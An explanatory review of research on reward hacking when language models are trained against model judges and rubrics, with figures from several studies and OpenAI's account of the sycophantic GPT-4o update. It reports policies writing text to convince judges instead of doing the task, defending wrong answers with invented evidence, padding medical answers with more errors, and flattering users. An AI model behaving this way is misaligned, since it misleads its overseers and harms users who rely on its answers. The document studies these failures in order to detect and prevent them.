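### Small judges that imitate a large one

The gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. It scored answers from many different models on a scale of 0 to 9, with instructions to put following the user's request first, then helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. In preliminary runs, policies had started to write answers designed to win high scores, so Liu and colleagues added a rule that any such answer should count as very poor.

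They then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. The judges without reasoning, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score and nothing else. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the text in which gpt-oss-120b worked out its verdict, a method called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning. If the gold judge gave a score of $s$ and the small judge gave $\hat{s}$, the small judge's reward was

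$$r=1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

or −1 if it gave no valid score. A judge that gave 7 where the gold judge gave 9 still earned 0.95, so this reward hardly penalises near misses. In practice the second stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut the share of malformed outputs from between 5 and 10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train three policies, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on about 117,000 prompts that they had not used for the judges, and capped answers at 2,048 tokens, far shorter than a research report. At intervals during training, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b each scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

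### Gold scores that fell, and gold scores that rose

Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the top score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed, as Gao and colleagues had found with scalar reward models. All the policies trained against these judges ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges raised the peak gold-judge score and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

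With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold judge's scores still fell, though less severely. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them also reached almost the highest possible training reward, but the gold judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A developer looking at these curves would probably have concluded that the policy had learned something important late in training.

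The strongest policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, learned to write text meant to convince a judge that it had responded well, instead of doing the task. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found this strategy in all of them. The gold judge gave such answers high marks even though it had a rule against them. Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

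### The same policy on a public benchmark

Arena-Hard-V2 is a widely used benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. It has 250 creative-writing requests and 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, as the judge. They also tested a second Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs.

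| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 preferred each policy's creative writing to the baseline's more often than it preferred its own writing to the baseline's. These figures include the benchmark's "style control", a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. The correction can't remove the effect of a strategy it wasn't designed to measure. It lowered the pairwise policy's scores from 99.2% and 97.2%, but the policy still matched o3 on the hard prompts. It raised the other policy's creative-writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%.

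The transfer is surprising because the policies were trained against small Qwen judges, while Arena-Hard uses a different judge and different prompts. The form of the verdict was also new to the single-score policy. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The judges involved date from 2025, and newer ones may reject these particular answers. Even so, if a policy was trained against a model judge, a high score on a benchmark that also uses a model judge is weak evidence that its answers are good.

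### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where, for scores like these, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer and $D_e$ is the difference expected if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, or 100 on the scale below. The last column describes the gold judge's view of the policies that each judge produced.

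| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubric | 89.7 | collapsed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | collapsed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | collapsed |
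| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | collapsed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | more severe hacking than medium effort |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies that the gold judge eventually rated very poorly. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt, and they gave the rubric to this 14-billion-parameter judge both when training it and when training the policies. On the static test, the rubric raised an untuned Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but it raised the tuned judge's agreement by only two points. The judge still gave one overall score, so this result is weak evidence about rewards that add up separate verdicts on each criterion.

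The two judges at 86.0 and 85.9 are an even closer comparison. The 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and the policies trained against it learned to exploit it. The 4-billion-parameter judge with distillation agreed with the gold judge no better, yet the policies trained against it kept improving on the gold judge's scores.

Pairwise judges showed the same split. After tuning, the judge without reasoning picked the gold judge's preferred answer 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge did so 94.8% of the time. Training against the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, while training against the reasoning judge produced the policy that nearly matched o3. Tuning on the gold judge's verdicts also mattered. When an untuned Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge, the policies trained against it soon earned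 higher rewards from it, but their scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement.

A static test misses so much partly because it samples ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits the judge. A sample of 738 would have only a 7% chance of containing one, even if the models behind the test set wrote such answers as often as the policy does. A training run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 answers each would contain about 120 on average, before counting any increase due to training.

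Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the gold judge's reasoning, and not just from its scores, can be critical. A less encouraging explanation is that distillation may have brought the two judges' mistakes closer together without making the small judge harder to exploit. A judge trained only on scores can match the gold judge on ordinary answers and still have weaknesses of its own. The policy learns to exploit those weaknesses, and the gold judge, which doesn't share them, gives the resulting answers low scores. A distilled judge copies how the gold judge reaches its verdicts, so an answer that fools one is more likely to fool the other. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because gpt-oss-120b both taught the judges and marked the results, but the 100 answers that Liu and colleagues read favour the less encouraging one.

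Raychev and colleagues found that judges giving only a verdict usually trained better policies than reasoning judges did, which appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. The difference may come partly from how the judges were trained. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge produced no reasoning for their reasoning judges to imitate, so these judges learned from its verdicts through GRPO. They resemble the undistilled judges in Liu and colleagues' study, which policies also hacked. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the one trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Training length may also matter, because most of Raychev and colleagues' runs stopped at about step 460, well before gold scores rose sharply in Liu and colleagues' runs. These differences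 can be only part of the explanation, because the two studies also used different tasks and training algorithms.

### What a model can stand in for

A synthetic gold judge keeps this kind of experiment controlled, because every small judge learns from the same source and the same final judge scores every policy. It supports comparisons such as "a larger judge of this type delays the collapse". How far it supports claims about what people prefer depends on whether the gold score rises or falls.

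A fall in gpt-oss-120b's scores is fairly good evidence that the answers got worse, because nothing in training pushed the policies to score low with that judge. When its scores collapsed while the training judge gave 9 out of 9, the answers had most likely become bad. A rise is much weaker evidence of improvement, because it can also come from a weakness that both judges share, as it did in the one policy that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. Most people would probably have rejected that policy's answers at a glance, since they did not do what the user had asked.

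The setting also favoured the small judges. They agreed with their teacher more closely than judges usually agree with people, and the distilled ones were trained on more written reasoning than human experts could hope to provide. A judge trained on human verdicts would probably make more mistakes, which a policy could exploit in the same way.

Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. They too point out that this doesn't show that the judge remains reliable on the stories that policies write after training.

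Evidence that different judges share weaknesses also comes from a test with known answers. For Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had taken no part in the training:

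| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

The wrong answers had also become more convincing to judges from other companies, though much less so to Llama. Acceptance did not become inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, so rewarding approval probably caused the inflation.

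The accuracy of 20% is artificially low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so low accuracy allows a larger gap. When the models could reason normally and got 76 to 88% of the problems right, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

### Human raters and persuasive wrong answers

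A human gold measure would have exposed the strategy in Liu and colleagues' study, but it has weaknesses too. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now several generations old. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a DeepSeek model of the same size to write programs. The reward for question answering came from a reward model trained on human judgements. The reward for programming depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

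Forty-five people then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
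|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters remained careful, using the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its faulty programs could pass every test a rater wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first.

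A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts), attributes much of this effect to major bugs in the training setup. It reports that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, and that the policy received only the first few hundred tokens, too little to answer the question in about 87% of cases. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, with little basis for assessing correctness, could reward only plausible arguments.

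When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy was barely above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than it explains the original decline in accuracy.

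In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people did approve wrong answers more often when they came from the trained models. This is poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has the same effect, though Chandna and colleagues consider it plausible. The flaw in the setup is easy to repeat with a model judge. A judge that scores a research report without access to the cited papers can't check the citations either, and will tend to reward those that sound right.

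### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on human approval has also gone wrong in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

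OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI said there that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse. OpenAI published no training curves or comparison runs, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

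Unlike in the experiments with model judges, the new signal in this case came from people, who did not have to assess accuracy or their own long-term interests when they clicked. It was also one of several signals, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their policies only on the judge's score. Many users liked the policy's answers, so it could get good ratings without producing strange answers that a reader would reject. Making a model judge better at predicting those ratings would not have fixed the problem.

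In each of these cases, the check had the same weakness as the reward. Before release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

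## Results of training against rubrics

A single overall score doesn't show whether the judge rewarded an answer for correct content or for its length and confident tone. A rubric should reduce this kind of error. Mahmoud and colleagues write that a rubric divides quality into readable subgoals instead of leaving the judge to represent it implicitly, and developers can look up which subgoals an answer met. One wrong verdict also changes the reward only slightly, by about 4 percentage points on average in the medical rubrics they analysed, which have about 26 criteria per prompt.

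*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the intended quality, random error and the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favouring long answers. Averaging many verdicts shrinks the random error but not a bias that affects most of them. Suppose an answer misses 18 of 26 equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly credits each of those 18 with a probability of 15%. If the errors are independent, the answer gets 2.7 wrong credits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 credits, or about 6 points of reward out of 100. If training then leads the policy to write in a way that raises the probability to 50% on all 18, the average rises to nine wrong credits, which adds 24 points.

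Some criteria also recur from prompt to prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Dropout* that rubric collections contain many generic items, such as a requirement that answers be well organised. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the content.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of prompt set (12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-4o-mini had made far more errors in their tests before training, so it is the weak judge here and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. The other training settings were the same in all four runs, including 16 answers per prompt, a limit of 2,000 tokens per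 answer and a small KL penalty.

Every 25 steps, the researchers sampled answers to 300 held-out prompts per field. The training judge and the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked these answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, but the panel's reward rose much less. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then stayed roughly level. The policy improved at first, unlike the policies in Wang's mathematics experiments. With the strong judge, the training and panel rewards stayed close together throughout.

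### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward can combine real improvement with credit that the judge gives by mistake. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

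For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel marks the criterion as not met. The sums run over all criteria and test prompts. Here is an invented example with a single prompt:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
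| B | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| C | 2 | not met | met | 1 |
| D | 4 | met | met | 0 |

Criteria A, B and C are new credits, with a total weight of 10. B, with a weight of 3, is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. C doesn't count because one panel member accepts it, and D doesn't count because the judge had already credited it at step 100. The measure is therefore conservative, unless all three panel members make the same mistake.

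| Field | Weak judge, start to end | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The strong judge's rates did not trend upward. By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for content that no panel member accepted.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes, because real improvements become rarer. If 39 of 100 equally weighted new credits are wrong at first, and later 39 are wrong but only 21 are correct, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues write that training produced more of the same errors, which suggests that the number of wrong credits also grew. In either case, most of the new credit that the update reinforces at that stage is wrong.

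More capable policies also exploited the weak judge. In repeats of the medical run against that judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel's reward reached higher levels, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

### Two checks on the decline

HealthBench provides a check with physician-written criteria and a grader, GPT-4.1, that was neither a training judge nor a panel member. On a fixed set of 1,000 conversations, the starting model scored 0.214. The medical policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed almost level after that.

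Yang and colleagues found a larger decline in their runs without the remedy they were testing. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold measure. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to prompts from other datasets. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

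A gold judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower every score equally and so could not cause the decline, but a judge whose errors changed as the policy changed could. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late answer in the science run also reached the length limit, so some of the decline may come from answers that were cut off.

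### Three kinds of wrong credit

To find out why the training judges wrongly gave credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the training judge's and the panel's explanations, then described in one sentence what had gone wrong. These descriptions fall into three groups of similar size.

In the first group (36.0% of cases), the answer meets only part of a compound requirement. For example, the criterion might be "advises against ibuprofen and names a safer painkiller", while the answer only advises against ibuprofen. The grading instructions already required every judge to fail a criterion if any required part was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much.

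In the second (34.6%), the judge treats implied content as stated. For example, the criterion is "states that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding", and the answer only calls the combination dangerous. A judge can fill in the bleeding risk, but the patient may not know about it.

The remaining 29.4% are loose matches of topic or concept. For example, the criterion is "names black stools as a warning sign", and the answer tells the patient to look out for digestive problems.

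In all three examples, a policy can earn credit with general, on-topic statements. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these errors come from basic limits of checking answers against rubrics, not from weaknesses of one model. The evidence for this is moderate, because using the same rubrics for both judges and the same models to sort all the errors would also make the proportions similar.

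### Deleting the evidence

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. For one version, GPT-5.5 removed everything the criterion required and kept the general statements around it. For the other, a control, it removed general statements and kept the required content. The training judges then graded both versions.

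| Judge | Credit that survived removal of the required content | Credit that survived removal of general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The first column would be close to zero if the judges had relied on the required content. Removing that content reduced the credit GPT-4o-mini gave by only 11 points more than removing general statements did. GPT-5.4-mini was more sensitive to the content but still gave credit in most cases.

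These figures assume that GPT-5.5 removed every trace of the required content, since a leftover hint could justify some of the credit. The sample also included only answers that the training judge had passed, and some of those may have lacked the content from the start. Any credit they kept after the edit is still wrong, but the judge had already made the same error before it.

In an example from Fan and Yoon's own runs, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule differs between regions. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

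Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations against each of the two judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. They used one random seed per setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary across seeds.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

The strong judge made fewer mistakes, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that better checking does not remove. On 500 prompts, they compared the starting model's answers with those of the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without.

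With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Leaving out prompts with a tie in either comparison, 432 remain:

| | Starting model preferred without the rubric | Trained model preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model preferred with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model preferred with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

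The panel reversed its preference on 304 of these prompts (70%) when it no longer had the rubric. The judges and the answers were the same, so errors in applying the criteria can't be the main explanation.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
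| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric, but their instructions favoured short, accurate answers. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. This probably strengthened their preference for the starting model. A judge with neutral instructions might have given more credit for completeness.

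The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model in 57% of untied comparisons. Training against the weak judge reduced overall quality more than training against the strong one. GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 2.26 points versus 0.95 on the original medical prompts, and by 1.65 versus 0.31 in science.

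Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting with one random seed, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the comparison with three seeds, a different family of policies (Qwen3) and a different training judge. The table shows how often two judges, working without a rubric, preferred the starting model among pairs with a clear winner.

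| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one run or to the choice of judges. In science, the two judges disagreed. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Both judges preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing.

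The medical policy also did badly on physician-written criteria that were not used in its training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral must not be easy to miss in a long text.

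### What the rubrics ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward adding material and rarely penalise it. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two classes. Presence criteria give credit for including something, such as a particular fact, three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence criteria concern what an answer should avoid, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the rubric weight and absence criteria 8.6%.

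The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer might mislead. The exact share depends on how the criteria are sorted. The presence class includes style criteria, such as using language a layperson can understand, which adding text doesn't necessarily satisfy. Without these, presence criteria still make up about 79% of the weight.

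During training, the share of presence criteria that the medical policy met, weighted by importance, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence advising the reader to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question, so it is easy to add. On specific factual statements, which carry half the weight, the share rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

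Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt to remove differences in difficulty between prompts. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01).

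The last figure suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and an answer with 60 contains three. The judges' scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, so the first answer would get about 5 out of 7 and the second about 3. The longer answer exposes a patient to more false statements, but the policy may not have become less accurate per claim.

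All of this is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Length, the number of claims and the number of criteria met all increase during training, so they would correlate even if none caused another.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports experiments that change one thing at a time. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. So length alone doesn't seem to explain the harm, although the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's.

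The paper instead attributes the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missing decision with several easy points. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while paraphrasing alone changed it by 1.1.

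In a further run, related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them. The wording of the criteria was unchanged, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, which supports the paper's explanation. The same paper also reports that the score rose to 34.2 when every rubric included an added criterion for answering the question and staying within its scope, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Each change recovered roughly 30% of the loss, so both faults probably contribute.

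### Gains that remain

Training against rubrics can still be useful. In the medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose by almost half, from 0.214 to 0.316, and the panel agreed with most of the new credit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6 for the 4-billion-parameter policies and from 44.0 to 50.4 for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

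Five of those seven benchmarks use a model judge, and so do the comparisons in which the trained policies won at writing. After Liu and colleagues' results with whole-answer judges, such wins need support from human readers or known answers. The other two benchmarks have answer keys, and their results are mixed:

| Benchmark and policy size | Before training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
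| GPQA-Diamond, 4B | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 42.9 | 49.8 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions), 4B | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| MedQA, 8B | 69.0 | 68.9 |

The gain on GPQA-Diamond at 4 billion parameters is uncertain, because the test has only 198 questions and the three seeds scored 39.4, 46.8 and 48.0. The gain is larger at 8 billion. Rubric training did not help on MedQA at either size, even though the policies had trained on medical prompts.

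Fan and Yoon report a much larger gain on PubMedQA, where a model reads the summary of a biomedical study and answers yes, no or maybe. Ordinary rubric training with a fixed judge raised accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.2% to 70.0% for Qwen3-8B. A small Gemma model improved only from 48.0% to 51.6%. But one of the six criteria for each training question contained the correct answer, and a judge can apply that criterion by comparing two words. The gain is therefore weak evidence about rubrics for questions that have no answer key.

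## Auditing the judge and monitoring the run

In almost all of these runs, the training judge's score rose whether or not the answers improved. A developer therefore needs other measurements to tell improvement from hacking, and should take some of them before training starts.

### Errors the policy can reach

To audit the judge, the developer first collects bad answers. These can come from published lists of known weaknesses, from the starting policy's poor outputs, or from good answers with the required content deleted, as in Fan and Yoon's test. The developer then runs them through the judge with the same prompt and settings that training will use, and records the false-positive rate for each kind.

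That rate doesn't show which weakness a policy will exploit, because GRPO can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it in the first place. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two probabilities. The propensity $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given bad pattern, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. With $N$ answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

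$$E=N\,p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

which is the number of answers with this pattern that the judge can be expected to reward in one step.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered maths problems while a judge compared its answers with the known solutions. The researchers studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics, such as stray symbols, bare claims to be correct and instructions to the grader. They measured the false-positive rate by submitting an answer of each kind to 471 problems, and the propensity by sampling the starting policy 4,000 times, which is about 5% of the number of answers generated in one training run. If a kind of answer never appears in those samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so at 256 answers per step its exposure is below 0.2 even if the judge always accepts it.

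One of their runs shows how the judge's worst error can matter less than a milder one:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority for an answer it never works out | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claims that a proof exists without giving it | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge accepted answers with a missing proof at a much higher rate than answers that claimed authority. But the policy initially claimed authority more than three times as often as it left out a proof, so claims of authority earned more than twice as many rewards. The policy began to exploit these claims at step 60 and never started exploiting missing proofs.

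Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main runs with seven judges, and in 12 of those runs the policy came to exploit at least one pattern. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (98% against 93%), yet policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

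Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, because exploitation started after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, but those runs lasted only 300 steps, and a pattern that is rewarded less often may need longer. In the fitted curve, exploitation starts after about $281/E^{1.03}$ steps, where $E$ is the exposure. If the curve holds for longer runs, a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would take hold near step 575.

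The score predicts only which pattern the model will exploit first. In four of the runs with just two planted patterns, the judge accepted the less exposed one more often, and in three of these it later replaced the pattern the model had exploited first. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule blocking the first pattern, the model began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than before. A developer who corrects the judge's most exposed error should therefore repeat the audit before training.

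These results come from an artificial setting. Only 19 of 174,760 answers by the original policy fitted any of the 14 patterns, and it exploited none of them in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning, using them in about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. In six further runs they planted two patterns in only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and in all six, exposure again identified the first one exploited. Another limitation is that the 12 successes in the main runs came from only three starting policies.

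An audit of this kind can rank only the patterns that someone has thought to test. In Wang's maths experiments, the judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions, which would not appear on any list of empty answers. A developer could reasonably extend the same calculation to the common ways a rubric judge gives credit wrongly. For example, they could multiply how often the policy offers a general statement in place of a required fact by how often the judge accepts such a statement. Lyu and colleagues did not test this extension.

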